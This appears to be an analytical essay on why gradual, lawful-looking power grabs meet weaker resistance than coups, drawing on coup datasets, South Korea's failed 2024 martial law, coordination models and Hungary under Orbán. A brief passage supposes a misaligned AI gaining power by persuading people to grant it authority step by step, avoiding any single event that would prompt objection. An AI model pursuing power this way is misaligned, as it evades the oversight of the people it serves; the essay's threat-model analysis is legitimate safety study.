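# Why gradual power grabs meet weaker resistance than coups, and what follows for an AI that gains power by persuasion

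## Coups, self-coups and gradual power grabs: definitions and the record

Some people seize power over a state suddenly and illegally, as soldiers do in a coup. In a *gradual power grab*, people gain lasting, hard-to-remove power through small steps that look legitimate. Over years, leaders may use court appointments, media laws and new election rules, most of them lawful on paper, until voters can hardly vote them out.

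Political scientists who study the subject have often suspected that gradual power grabs meet later and weaker resistance than coups do. The suspicion is reasonable but hard to check, because the large datasets on power grabs mostly record what leaders did and whether it worked. They contain much less on who resisted, how soon, and in what numbers.

### Four forms

The wider subject is called democratic backsliding. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) defines it as the state-led weakening or removal of any of the institutions that sustain an existing democracy. This definition is broad, so it helps to split it up.

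A *coup* is an illegal, open attempt by soldiers or other state elites to remove the sitting executive. For example, officers overthrew Mali's elected government in March 2012. In a *self-coup* (also called an *autogolpe*, or what Bermeo calls an executive coup), a leader already in office suddenly and illegally seizes extra power. In the best-known example, from 1992, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru dissolved Congress, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree.

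*Executive aggrandizement* is slower, and nobody new takes office. An elected executive weakens the checks on his power one at a time, mostly by legal means. In Bermeo's definition, either a vote of some kind decides each change or an official who won a free election lawfully orders it, so the leader can present it as what the voters asked for. In Turkey, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a 2010 referendum on about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law then gave the justice minister control over the bodies that appoint and discipline judges, and within six months more than 3,000 sitting judges had lost their posts.

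*Electoral capture*, which Bermeo calls strategic manipulation, means tilting electoral rules, media and resources to make the incumbent hard to beat, without open fraud on election day. Ecuador's president Rafael Correa changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats. In 2013 his party won 73% of legislative seats, and its strongest rival won less than 9%. Correa was also popular after programmes that sharply cut poverty, so nobody can say exactly how much the rules contributed to that result.

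### Which forms declined and which grew

Bermeo argues that blatant power grabs became rarer after the Cold War and subtler ones took their place. She counts five self-coups by elected leaders in the 1990s (in Peru, Armenia, Belarus, Zambia and Haiti) and only one, in Niger, between 2000 and 2013. Democracies also faced far fewer coups than in the 1960s. Western election monitors alleged fraud less often, while harassment of the opposition and disqualification of its leaders became more common.

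Even coup leaders changed how they presented their takeovers. The share of successful coups that came with a public promise to hold elections and restore democracy as soon as possible rose from 35% before 1990 to 85% afterwards. But Bermeo looked at twelve such coups in democracies between 1990 and 2012 and found that political and civil rights improved substantially after only one, in Lesotho.

Her explanation is that ambitious leaders respond to incentives. Donors cut aid after an illegal ouster and foreign observers monitor elections, so a leader who wants more power has good reason to work through a legislature or a referendum instead. If that is right, gradual power grabs have become more common partly because foreign governments punish other methods, and only partly, perhaps only slightly, because citizens fail to notice what is happening.

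The decline in self-coups may not have lasted. Chin and Wright, two political scientists who work on the Colpus coup dataset, wrote in *What is a self-coup?* (2024) that self-coups are becoming more common. They were writing about President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law in South Korea on 3 December 2024, which collapsed within hours. They class it as a self-coup, as does GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg. They count 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a figure given in the Asia Times version of the article.

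### What the datasets count

Other researchers report very different totals, largely because they define the event differently. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, lists 147 self-coups by sitting leaders between 1950 and 2022, and excludes another 90 incidents that did not fully meet his criteria. He reviewed eight earlier datasets and reports that scholars disagree even on where and when self-coups have happened. Baturo and Tolstrup (2023), in *Incumbent takeovers*, use a broader definition. They count 495 events between 1918 and 2019 in which a ruler expanded his own power, for example by closing a parliament or avoiding a term limit. These events involved 279 leaders in 132 countries, including both democracies and autocracies.

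The count that seems most relevant to gradual power grabs is in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, Zhu's 2024 doctoral thesis at the University of Essex. It covers attempts by incumbents to stay in office beyond their original limit by "extra-constitutional means", a term that includes some formally lawful manoeuvres. Of 83 such attempts between 1945 and 2023, 64 (77%) succeeded, compared with about 50% of classical coups.

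The breakdown by method makes it difficult to treat the gap as a measure of how little resistance the slow, lawful-looking route provokes.

| Method of staying in office | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling re-election | 37 | 26 |
| Removing term limits | 10 | 10 |
| Declaring oneself leader for life | 7 | 7 |
| Delaying elections | 5 | 5 |
| One-time extension | 5 | 4 |
| Changing the length of a term | 5 | 4 |
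| Moving supreme power to another office | 4 | 2 |
| Refusing election results | 3 | 0 |
| Installing a figurehead | 3 | 3 |
| Cancelling elections | 3 | 3 |
| Rigging elections | 1 | 0 |

Cancelling or delaying elections and declaring oneself leader for life are among the most flagrant power grabs, and all 15 attempts succeeded. Changing the constitution or the law to allow re-election failed in 11 of 37 attempts. If a lawful appearance were what weakened opposition, we would expect the flagrant attempts to fail more often. Zhu concludes that success depends on the leader's existing power, because rulers who already control the courts, the legislature and the security forces can act blatantly and still succeed. Zhu also lists gradual pace and legal cover among the reasons for the high overall success rate. These may well help, but the outcomes alone don't let us separate their effect from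 that of the leader's control.

Some of the table's rows are also unreliable, because they conflict with the text of the thesis. In the table, leaders who refused to accept an election result failed in all three attempts, but in the text, one such attempt in four succeeded. The text also describes Sukarno's 1963 bid to become president for life of Indonesia as a failure, but the table lists no failures under that method.

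The 77% and 50% figures are also hard to compare because the tasks differ. On the coup list that Powell and Clayton Thyne maintain, a coup succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. To do that, they have to remove whoever is in power, while an incumbent only has to stay there and already has the state's money and offices at hand. Only 30 of Zhu's 83 attempts took place in democracies, and Zhu's definition leaves out leaders who gain power without extending their time in office. A president who packs the courts and muzzles the press but leaves on schedule is not counted. For the same reason, the definition excludes much of what scholars call autocratic legalism, the use of elections, statutes and constitutional amendments to dismantle limits on power.

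A count limited to democracies is much lower. In *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, Laebens (2023) looked for elected leaders who, at about the same time, weakened their accountability both to courts and legislatures and to voters and the opposition. Laebens shortlisted countries where at least one expert rating of each kind of accountability had fallen significantly within five years, using ratings from V-Dem, a research project that scores democratic institutions worldwide. Laebens then checked the shortlist against country reports and added three cases from the literature, for a total of 26 cases from 1989 to 2019.

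Of the 22 cases that had concluded when Laebens wrote, six (27%) ended in a lasting takeover, Hungary among them. In eleven, the leader left office after losing an election or reaching a term limit, and in the other five the leader resigned, stepped down or fell to an uprising. The ratings tend to miss leaders who were stopped early, which suggests the true takeover rate is lower. But Laebens also leaves out leaders such as Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus, who came to power before one elected leader had replaced another in their countries, and including them could raise the rate.

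Most of the gap between 77% and 27% probably comes from different definitions of success. Zhu scores an attempt to extend a leader's time in office, while Laebens scores the whole effort to stay in power. Hipólito Mejía of the Dominican Republic removed the bar on a second term and then lost the election, which is a success by Zhu's definition and a failure by Laebens's. Carlos Menem of Argentina won a second term after a constitutional amendment in 1994, then argued that his first term should not count towards the limit, which the Supreme Court unanimously rejected in 1999. These cases show that opponents of a gradual power grab can win, but neither percentage measures whether they start later, or in smaller numbers, than opponents of a coup.

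### Resistance

There is less evidence about resistance itself, and some of it fits poorly with the idea that coups bring people onto the streets. Aslan and Özkan (2023), in *When do civilians resist military coup attempts?*, searched existing coup datasets for every case of civilian resistance to a military coup and found 19. Zhu cites 493 coup attempts since 1950. The two counts may not cover the same years or use the same definitions, but if they are roughly comparable, civilians mobilized against about one coup attempt in 26.

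Aslan and Özkan compared eight coups that civilians resisted with six that they did not. The two factors that mattered most were whether somebody had the networks to mobilize people in the capital and the largest cities, and whether the threatened leaders resisted. All fourteen coups were military moves against a government, so the openness of the attempt cannot explain why civilians resisted some and not others.

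Many citizens may also approve of a coup. Bermeo points to the huge numbers of people in Thailand who supported the unlawful removal of an elected official. Coupmakers or their favoured candidates won half of the post-coup elections that Western observers rated acceptable.

When resistance to a coup does form, though, it seems to form without much preparation. *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (Zunes 2017), a monograph for the International Center on Nonviolent Conflict, covers eight coup attempts that popular resistance defeated, including the Soviet coup of 1991 and the one in Burkina Faso in 2015, and four in which resistance failed. All twelve are cases of resistance, so they don't show how common resistance is. In the great majority of them, people had no extensive plan. That is what one would expect if everybody learns from the coup itself, at the same time, that they need to act.

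Gradual power grabs mostly lack such a moment. Bermeo argues that changes to district boundaries or voter registration are too arcane to draw crowds. Judges and journalists who object are easy to dismiss as special interests, and civic groups with foreign funding as foreign tools. She therefore expects "only fragmented resistance". In *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, Riedl, McCoy and colleagues compare 15 countries and find that opposition parties are slow to join forces when a leader works through a loyal parliamentary majority, because it remains uncertain whether democracy is under threat. The leader has good reason to feed that uncertainty, for instance by claiming that some greater threat calls for a stronger executive. Ordinary citizens may see only an omnibus bill that mixes harmless changes with harmful ones.

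Yet Riedl and colleagues also find that opponents can still fight back through elections when a leader takes this route, since he needs a working legislature for his own legitimacy. Backsliding also becomes easier to see once laws plainly suppress rights or limit the opposition, at which point it may no longer look gradual, or even be gradual.

Bermeo herself raises the most serious problem for the comparison, which is that executive aggrandizement happens where majority support for it is already growing and the opposition is already weak from its own failures and divisions. Resistance might then be weak because many people approve and the rest are in disarray, and the small size of the steps might matter little. An ideal test would compare two attempts by the same leader, with the same support, to gain the same powers, once openly and once gradually. No such pair of cases exists, but experiments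 that vary what a politician does can approximate it, as can close study of cases in which public support, pace and legality did not vary together.

Such evidence can test a modest claim, that open seizures make coordinated resistance easier but do not guarantee it. Most people will risk resisting only if they expect enough others to do the same, and a sudden illegal act gives them all the same reason to resist at the same time. They still need networks, leaders and a wish to defend the government under attack. Quick, broad resistance to small lawful-looking steps would count against the claim, particularly if it were as common as resistance to coups with similar public backing. A single coup that met no resistance would not refute the claim, but a long run of them would leave it with little practical importance.

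The same question would arise if a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse, gained authority by persuading people to grant it. Each grant might look sensible to the people who made it, and there might be no single event to prompt everyone else to object.

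## South Korea, December 2024: an open seizure defeated in six hours

South Koreans had a single event to react to. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. Parliament voted to end it about two and a half hours later, and it was over by 4:30 in the morning.

### The night of 3 December

Yoon began speaking at 10:23 p.m. according to Thai PBS World's *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul*, or at 10:30 according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of sympathising with North Korea. No president had declared martial law since 1980, the year of General Chun Doo-hwan's military coup.

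By 10:40 the main opposition party had called for an emergency session of parliament. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own People Power Party, backed the call to annul the declaration while on his way there. Politicians on both sides knew what to aim for, because the constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's members request it (Reuters, *South Korea's short-lived martial law*).

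The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey to the Assembly for nearly 23 minutes. He asked people to come and help lawmakers get inside, and near the end of the video he climbed over a fence. *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance* (Rising and Kim, 2024) describes crowds already gathering when martial law took effect at 11:00. At 11:28 the military announced controls on the media and suspended political activity, though it took no immediate steps to enforce the order. Buses brought in more police and helicopters brought in soldiers. One group of protesters surrounded an armoured vehicle and blocked it until police cleared them away.

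More than 150 lawmakers, enough for a quorum, had reached parliament by about midnight, but many who came after the soldiers had trouble getting to the main chamber. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, got there at about 12:35 a.m. and opened the session at 12:47, according to ABC News' *A look at the events that led up to the detention*. Some soldiers broke windows to enter the building but never reached the chamber. At around 1 a.m. the lawmakers voted 190 to 0 to lift martial law, with 18 of the votes coming from Yoon's party. Troops and police began to leave soon afterwards. Yoon then returned to television to say he had ordered the withdrawal, and martial law formally ended at about 4:30 a.m. after a cabinet meeting.

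Yoon had wanted the soldiers to do much more. In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the Constitutional Court found that he told commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside, because the lawmakers did not yet seem to have a quorum. He also phoned the national police chief six times, and the chief ordered a complete blockade of the Assembly. The defence minister told the head of military counterintelligence to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the speaker and the party leaders. Other troops entered the National Election Commission without a warrant, confiscated staff members' phones and filmed the computer systems.

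### Removal and trials

Lawmakers took longer to agree on removing Yoon than on reversing his decree. A first impeachment motion never reached a vote. They passed a second on 14 December, and on 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office, 111 days after it received the case. Hong reports in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the judges rejected Yoon's main defence, that he had declared martial law only as a warning about the opposition's abuse of its majority, because the law does not allow martial law for that purpose. They did accept that the opposition had obstructed him and had failed to compromise as it should have.

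On 19 February 2026 a criminal court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* explains that the judges saw the core of the crime as sending troops to paralyse the Assembly for a considerable period, along with the attempts to arrest politicians and take control of the election commission, and not as the declaration itself. They sentenced the former defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to 30 years and the former police chief to 12. They acquitted two other defendants because the evidence did not establish that these men knew of the aim and agreed to it.

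The life sentence is not final. Prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, and the Seoul High Court plans to rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

The Supreme Court has already settled two smaller cases. In July 2026 it upheld Yoon's seven-year sentence for denying cabinet members their right to deliberate, falsifying the official proclamation and using presidential guards to resist arrest (Los Angeles Times, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). In November it upheld his acquittal on a perjury charge (Xinhua, *S. Korea's top court upholds acquittal of ex-President Yoon on perjury charges*, 2026). In another case, prosecutors accused Yoon of sending drones to Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. An appeals court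 cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026 (Shin and Lee, *Court cuts Yoon's sentence to 23 years*).

### Why citizens must agree on what counts as a violation

A single group of citizens usually cannot stop a ruler who commands the army. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) therefore models policing a ruler as a *coordination problem*, in which each person will act only if they expect enough others to act.

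In the simplest version of Weingast's model, one ruler faces two groups of citizens. The ruler can abuse one group and stay in power as long as the other does not join the resistance. Resisting requires sacrifice and fails if only one group tries it, so the abused group has little reason to resist alone. The ruler can also bribe the other group to stand aside by sharing the proceeds. Even without a bribe, the groups may disagree about whether any abuse occurred, because they have different interests and different ideas about what the state owes them. In this model, democracy is stable when officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits, which they will if they expect the groups to respond together. That requires citizens to agree on what counts as a violation and to expect one another to act on it.

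James Fearon's 2011 model shows how elections can help people coordinate resistance. People see only part of what their government does, and they can't easily tell how angry everyone else is. If the rules call for regular elections and the ruler cancels one or blatantly steals it, everyone gets the same signal at about the same time, so a careful ruler will avoid sending it. *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability* (Ingham 2025) builds on both models and quotes Fearon on elected rulers who undermine democracy in steps "too small to provide a clear signal that rebellion is called for".

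For the signal to work, people must also know that others have received it. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. No large country could meet that standard, so Ingham settles for an approximation, in which almost everyone who hears of an act is confident about whether it was legitimate and confident that almost everyone else agrees. Sending soldiers into parliament after a televised declaration of martial law comes fairly close. Charging an opposition politician with a crime usually doesn't, because outsiders would need to know how good the evidence is and whether the prosecutor would have charged a politician from the ruling party on the same facts. Even someone who has worked this out may doubt that many others have.

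### A worked example with ten groups

Suppose ten groups, such as unions, churches and parties, could resist a ruler, and resistance succeeds only if at least six take part. Each group independently judges the ruler's act to be a violation with probability *q*. A group that joins gains 2 if resistance succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, and a group that does not join gets 0. If *p* is the chance of success when the group joins, joining is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 on average, which is positive only if *p* is above one third.

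Suppose one group sees a violation and believes that every other group that sees one will join. It needs at least five of the other nine to join.

| Chance that a group sees a violation (*q*) | Chance that at least five of the other nine do | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.10 | Stay home |
| 0.4 | 0.27 | Stay home |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Join |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | Join |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | Join |

The switch comes at a *q* of about 0.43. At 0.4, four of the ten groups on average see a violation, and those that do all stay home. An observer would see no resistance and might conclude that nobody minded. The ruler also doesn't need to convince everyone that the act is legitimate, because once a little over half the groups are likely to miss the violation, the rest have reason to give up.

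A *bright line* is a limit so clear that nearly everyone agrees when a ruler has crossed it. In the example, an act that crosses a bright line has a *q* near 0.9, and a small, lawful-looking step might have a *q* of 0.4. These numbers are illustrative.

The table also gives all ten groups the same *q*, which doesn't fit a polarised country. Suppose five groups oppose the ruler and see a violation with probability 0.9, while the other five support him and see one with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, which was enough for resistance in the table. But success takes six groups, so at least one supporting group has to join the opposition. An opposition group that sees a violation now has only a 0.29 chance of finding five partners, so it doesn't resist. A supporting group that sees one doesn't resist either, because it can't succeed without the opposition. A ruler with a loyal base can therefore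 avoid resistance to an act that would have provoked it if disapproval had been equally common in every group.

Agreement alone isn't enough, though. Even with *q* at 0.9 for every group, "nobody acts" remains an equilibrium, meaning no group can do better by changing only its own choice. A group that expects the other nine to stay home will stay home too, because joining alone brings a certain loss of 1. The 0.999 in the table applies only if the groups already believe that those who see a violation will join.

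People can escape this trap if they have a *focal point*, something that lets them take the same action without arranging it. The constitutional vote was a good one for South Koreans. Lawmakers knew they had to get into one particular building and vote, and citizens who wanted to help knew where to go. Lee's livestream reinforced this, since anyone watching could see him making his way in and could guess that many others were watching too.

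Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue more generally that law can help ordinary people coordinate to punish offenders. People need a shared way to decide who deserves punishment, and an institution that states the rules publicly can provide one if the rules are clear, open, stable and universal. Hadfield and Weingast have in mind punishments such as refusing to deal with an offender or damaging their reputation, so applying the argument to a crowd that faces armed soldiers takes some extrapolation. But it suggests why a limit written down beforehand can be more useful than one that people must agree on during a crisis, which is also part of the case for tripwires for AI.

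### Other reasons why Yoon failed

The South Korean case fits the model well, but several other explanations could account for much of what happened that night. The most obvious is that the soldiers came late. GIGA says lawmakers were able to enter the building because mobilisation was delayed, and suggests that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded. The criminal court also considered the plan not very sophisticated and noted efforts to limit the use of live ammunition and physical force. If troops had sealed the chamber before Yoon spoke, the same public agreement might have produced a large protest outside, but lawmakers could not have voted there.

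Some soldiers and police also seem to have had little wish to succeed. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the "passive performance of duties by the military and police". Moon Hyung-bae, who read out the verdict as acting chief justice, gave a radio interview, reported by Asia Business Daily, in which he connected that finding to Yoon's claim that he never meant martial law to last. The judges evidently thought martial law ended early because other people stopped Yoon. GIGA likewise describes soldiers who refused orders or deliberately stalled, but adds that significant parts of the deployed units obeyed.

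It's hard to say whether reluctant soldiers are a rival explanation, because an officer deciding whether to stall also faces a coordination problem. Refusing alone could ruin him, but he might be safe if others refused too. A large crowd and an imminent vote would make him more confident that others would hesitate. But some officers may have balked at the orders before they saw any crowd, and in that case the protesters deserve less of the credit.

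Memory of 1980 may also have mattered. People who knew what had followed the last declaration of martial law could more easily tell what this one meant, and the Constitutional Court accused Yoon of repeating a dark history of abused emergency powers. This memory is probably a large part of why South Koreans so clearly recognized the declaration as a seizure of power. The same declaration might alarm people less in a country without that history.

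Yoon was also politically weak. The opposition had won the April 2024 legislative elections by a landslide, and he faced scandals involving his wife and his party. A more popular president might have met less resistance for the same act, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Yoon's weakness could well explain why the crowds were so large, but it can't explain why they formed within about half an hour of his speech, because he had been weak for months.

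The election also gave lawmakers outside Yoon's party enough votes to lift martial law on their own. They cast 172 of the 190 votes to lift it, and only 151 were needed. A ruler whose own party controls parliament would have much less to fear from the same constitutional clause.

### When an open seizure succeeds

South Korea's history shows that a seizure of power can succeed even when it is obvious. In October 1972 President Park Chung-hee, a former general who had first taken power in a 1961 coup, declared martial law, dissolved the National Assembly and banned political activity. In a referendum held under martial law, voters then approved a new constitution that let him stay in office indefinitely. He ruled until his intelligence chief shot him in 1979.

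Park's self-coup was at least as open as Yoon's, so few people can have doubted what he was doing. Two explanations fit the outcome. The country may have settled into the equilibrium of the ten-group example in which nobody acts, since Park had dissolved the body that might have provided a focal point and had a firm hold on the army. Or the payoffs may have been different. If a group loses 5 instead of 1 when an attempt fails, it needs a chance of success above 0.71 before it will join, and repression could easily push the real chance below that.

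Yoon's failure is also only one case, and the incumbents in Zhu's data who openly cancelled or delayed elections all succeeded. Open seizures give opponents a chance to coordinate, but many rulers have evidently been strong enough to survive it.

The consensus against Yoon did not last long. His party's leaders at first repudiated his decision to send troops to the Assembly, but four months later the public was sharply divided, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). GIGA reports that a growing number of conservative groups justified martial law. On 19 January 2025 a mob of Yoon's supporters stormed a Seoul courthouse and searched for the judge who had approved his detention.

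Ingham argues that such divisions can weaken later resistance. When an official does something of doubtful legitimacy, some citizens accept it and others protest. Even if both sides are sincere, each can easily conclude that the other cares only about its own party, and both then expect less help the next time somebody attacks democracy. The argument is theoretical, and South Korea fits a strong version of it poorly. Yoon and the opposition had fought for two years over vetoes, impeachments and budgets, which should have left plenty of mistrust, yet 18 lawmakers from his party voted with the opposition that night. Perhaps troops in parliament were alarming enough to outweigh that mistrust.

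If the prosecutors are right about the drones, Yoon had tried to make his seizure of power look less like a seizure. South Korean presidents can declare martial law to cope with a military threat. If North Korea had retaliated, many more people might have thought the declaration justified, or at least been unsure, and *q* would have fallen.

Yoon had also taken slower steps. GIGA describes how he gave former prosecutors key government posts, used prosecutors against political opponents and critical media, and put alumni of his old high school in important military, police and intelligence positions. From July 2024 opposition lawmakers challenged his choices for defence minister and senior commands, and some publicly asked whether he was preparing for martial law. Plans for it apparently dated back to March. But people had to infer from the appointments what he might do later, and Kim Yong-hyun,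 his choice for defence minister, was still in office in December. The contrast with the response to martial law is some evidence that gradual steps meet weaker resistance. However, a new defence minister gave Yoon much less power than closing parliament would have, so people had good reason to react less strongly.

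## Hungary, 2010 to 2026: power concentrated by lawful steps

Yoon's appointments gave him little power that he could use without soldiers. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister from 2010 to 2026, gained much more through appointments and statutes alone. For most of those 16 years, his party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic coalition partner held two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution without opposition votes.

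### How Fidesz changed the rules

Fidesz won about 53% of the vote and 68% of the seats in April 2010. Electoral rules it had inherited gave it the extra seats, so its first supermajority did not come from electoral capture. Parliament had one chamber and could amend the constitution with a single two-thirds vote. *Autocratic Legalism*, by the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele (2018), treats Hungary as the archetypal case and describes how Fidesz replaced the constitution and passed thousands of pages of new law in one term.

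Orbán moved early to control the Constitutional Court. Fidesz amended the constitution to take control of nominations to the court, bar it from reviewing most budget and tax laws while public debt stayed high, and raise the number of judges from 11 to 15. It also let individuals bring complaints to the court about violations of their rights, so it could argue that more cases required more judges. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had similarly enlarged Turkey's constitutional court and opened it to individual complaints a year earlier. Scheppele says critics in both countries could not tell whether the government was packing the court or giving it resources it badly needed. Fidesz still took three years to capture the court.

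Parliament adopted the new constitution in April 2011 with the votes of the governing parties alone, while two opposition parties boycotted the vote. The government presented the new text as a final break with communism, because the old one was formally an amended version of the 1949 constitution. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, criticised the haste and the many subjects left to *cardinal laws*, statutes that only a two-thirds majority can change. Hispán (2026), in *Observation of the parliamentary elections in Hungary*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, explains that Fidesz used the two-thirds rule, which normally pushes parties to compromise, to stop future majorities from reversing its decisions.

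The new constitution and an accompanying statute also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62. The government said it wanted one retirement age across the public service and more openings for young lawyers. But the most senior judges ran the courts, and Scheppele reports that their early retirement opened nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. Hungary's Constitutional Court struck the rule down in July 2012, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against it that November. By then the government had filled many of the posts, and many of the retired judges took compensation instead of returning.

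In 2010, Fidesz passed laws regulating the media. They created a Media Council whose members serve nine-year terms and need a two-thirds vote in parliament, so Fidesz could choose all of them. The government defended the laws by pointing to similar rules elsewhere in Europe, but journalists and the OSCE's media freedom representative objected. Later, state money probably mattered as much as regulation. Hispán reports that the government was the largest advertiser and placed its advertisements disproportionately with friendly outlets.

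The electoral law of 2011, also a cardinal law, cut parliament from 386 seats to 199. Voters choose 106 members in single-member districts, where the candidate with the most votes wins, and the other 93 from national party lists. Many countries with such mixed systems use the lists to compensate parties that lose in the districts, but Hungary also compensates the winners. If a candidate wins a district by 25,000 votes to 18,000, the loser's party adds 18,000 votes to its list total, and the winner's party adds 6,999, the margin minus one. In 2014 Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority with about 45% of the vote.

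Fidesz kept adjusting the system. In 2024 parliament redrew more than a third of the districts, moving two seats from Budapest, where the opposition was strong, to the surrounding county. The official reason, that people had moved, was true. The *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR, the OSCE's election-monitoring office, accepts that the old boundaries needed correction but faults parliament for acting without an independent body or open consultation. The Venice Commission also criticised the new map.

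Orbán's government turned to emergency powers last. It used the pandemic to extend its powers, and in 2022 it declared a "state of danger" because of the war in Ukraine, which let it issue decrees that restricted rights more than ordinary law allows. The authorities repeatedly extended the state of danger, most recently until May 2026, and ODIHR found that many of the decrees had nothing to do with the war. A February 2026 decree effectively blocked several pending court cases over the taxation of municipalities run by the opposition.

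### Autocratic legalism and the "Frankenstate"

In her account of autocratic legalism, Scheppele distinguishes legalism, which requires only that lawmakers follow the proper procedure, from constitutionalism, which also requires that laws respect rights and keep power in check. A government can follow the proper procedure every time while dismantling those rights and checks. She suggests people should be suspicious when an elected leader launches a sustained attack on the institutions that check him, even if he does so lawfully and in the name of his voters.

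People may miss this because they are watching for other signs. Scheppele argues that most of us learn to recognise authoritarianism from simplified stories about Hitler and Stalin, which feature paramilitaries, a violent takeover of institutions and mass imprisonment. A leader who avoids all three can truthfully say he looks nothing like Hitler or Stalin.

He can also point to other democracies. In a 2013 article, Scheppele called the result of such borrowing a "Frankenstate", a state assembled from parts that work reasonably well where they came from. Her main example combines American and German election rules. American politicians draw district lines to favour their own party, but they do so state by state, and districts must have nearly equal populations. Germany lets district sizes vary by up to 15% either way, but it shares out seats in proportion to the national vote, so district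 sizes hardly affect the result. A government that combines partisan maps from the United States with unequal districts from Germany, without either country's safeguards, can steal an election.

Suppose a million voters live in ten districts. The ruling party draws six districts of 90,000 voters and four of 115,000, all within 15% of the average. It wins each of the smaller districts by 52% to 48% and loses each of the larger ones by 80% to 20%. This gives it 60% of the seats with 37% of the vote. With equal districts it would have needed 39%, so the unequal sizes account for little of the harm. If seats followed the national vote, as in Germany, the party would get about 37% of them however it drew the map. Most of the harm comes from combining a partisan map with winner-take-all seats, and checking each district against the legal size limit would not reveal it. Hungary's list seats made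 the effect there milder than in this example.

However, every constitution combines borrowed parts, and almost any new rule might be harmful in some combination. The charge of building a Frankenstate could therefore fit any reform critics dislike, unless they can show how particular rules interact, as they can with the rules that turn votes into seats.

### Stealth authoritarianism

Ozan Varol, another legal scholar, reached a similar view in a 2015 article called *Stealth Authoritarianism*. He means by this term the use of legal mechanisms found in respectable democracies for anti-democratic ends, and he lists six ways to do it:

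- Rulers use judicial review to strengthen their position, for instance by having friendly judges strike down what opponents do.
- They sue critics for libel instead of censoring them.
- They write electoral laws that keep rivals out or make it harder for them to win.
- They prosecute opponents for ordinary crimes such as tax evasion.
- They use surveillance laws to collect material for blackmail or smears.
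- They adopt some real or apparent democratic reforms, which win them legitimacy at home and abroad.

Hungary fits some of these much better than others. The electoral law is a clear case of the third. As an example of the first, Hispán relays reports that the Constitutional Court annulled several judgments in which the Curia, Hungary's supreme court, had found violations by public broadcasters during election campaigns. The new right to complain to the Constitutional Court resembles the last, because it was a real gain for individuals and also helped justify the extra judges.

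Like Bermeo, Varol blames foreign pressure for part of the trend. But he thinks stealth authoritarianism does less harm than open repression and can sometimes leave room for democracy to recover.

### Why objections came to little

Tens of thousands of people demonstrated in Budapest in January 2012, just after the new constitution took effect, but the government kept the constitution. In October 2014 even larger crowds marched against a planned tax on internet use, and Orbán dropped the plan within days. The comparison is rough because a single tax is much easier to give up than a constitution. Still, everyone could see what the tax would cost them, while opponents of the new court rules had to explain why those rules would matter years later.

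Haggard and Kaufman (2021) surveyed 16 countries in *The Anatomy of Backsliding*. Like Riedl and colleagues, they concluded that uncertainty about whether a leader has crossed the line holds the opposition back. In the example with ten groups, a government could split an act that nine groups would call a violation into several steps that only four would object to, and meet no resistance at any step. This assumes that people judge each step separately. If they consider the steps together, later steps should alarm more of them, and a government would have to slow down or keep persuading people that the earlier steps had done no harm.

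Courts often cannot add up the steps in this way, because they rule only on the question before them. The EU's court treated the forced retirements as age discrimination, which the relevant EU law covers. It accepted the government's stated aims as legitimate but found the measure disproportionate. Nobody had asked it to rule on whether Fidesz was taking over the judiciary. The European Commission likewise objected to a few provisions of the media laws in early 2011, including the rules on registration and balanced coverage. Hungary amended those provisions, but Fidesz's appointees stayed in charge of the regulator.

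Fidesz was still able to use this pattern in 2023, when parliament set up a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate foreign influence. The office later accused independent media and civic groups of serving foreign interests. The anti-corruption group Transparency International Hungary challenged the law, but according to ODIHR, the Constitutional Court rejected the complaint in 2024, partly because the office cannot issue binding decisions. Even if that is correct, an official body can damage a newspaper's reputation through accusations alone.

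### What the European Union did

EU institutions understood early what was happening but took years to act. In July 2013 the European Parliament adopted a report that criticised the Hungarian changes as a systemic trend. In September 2018 it triggered Article 7 of the EU treaty, a procedure that can end with a country losing its vote, but only if the other governments first agree unanimously. The other governments held hearings but reached no finding against Hungary. In November 2025 the Parliament, which by then was calling Hungary an "electoral autocracy", was still asking them to act.

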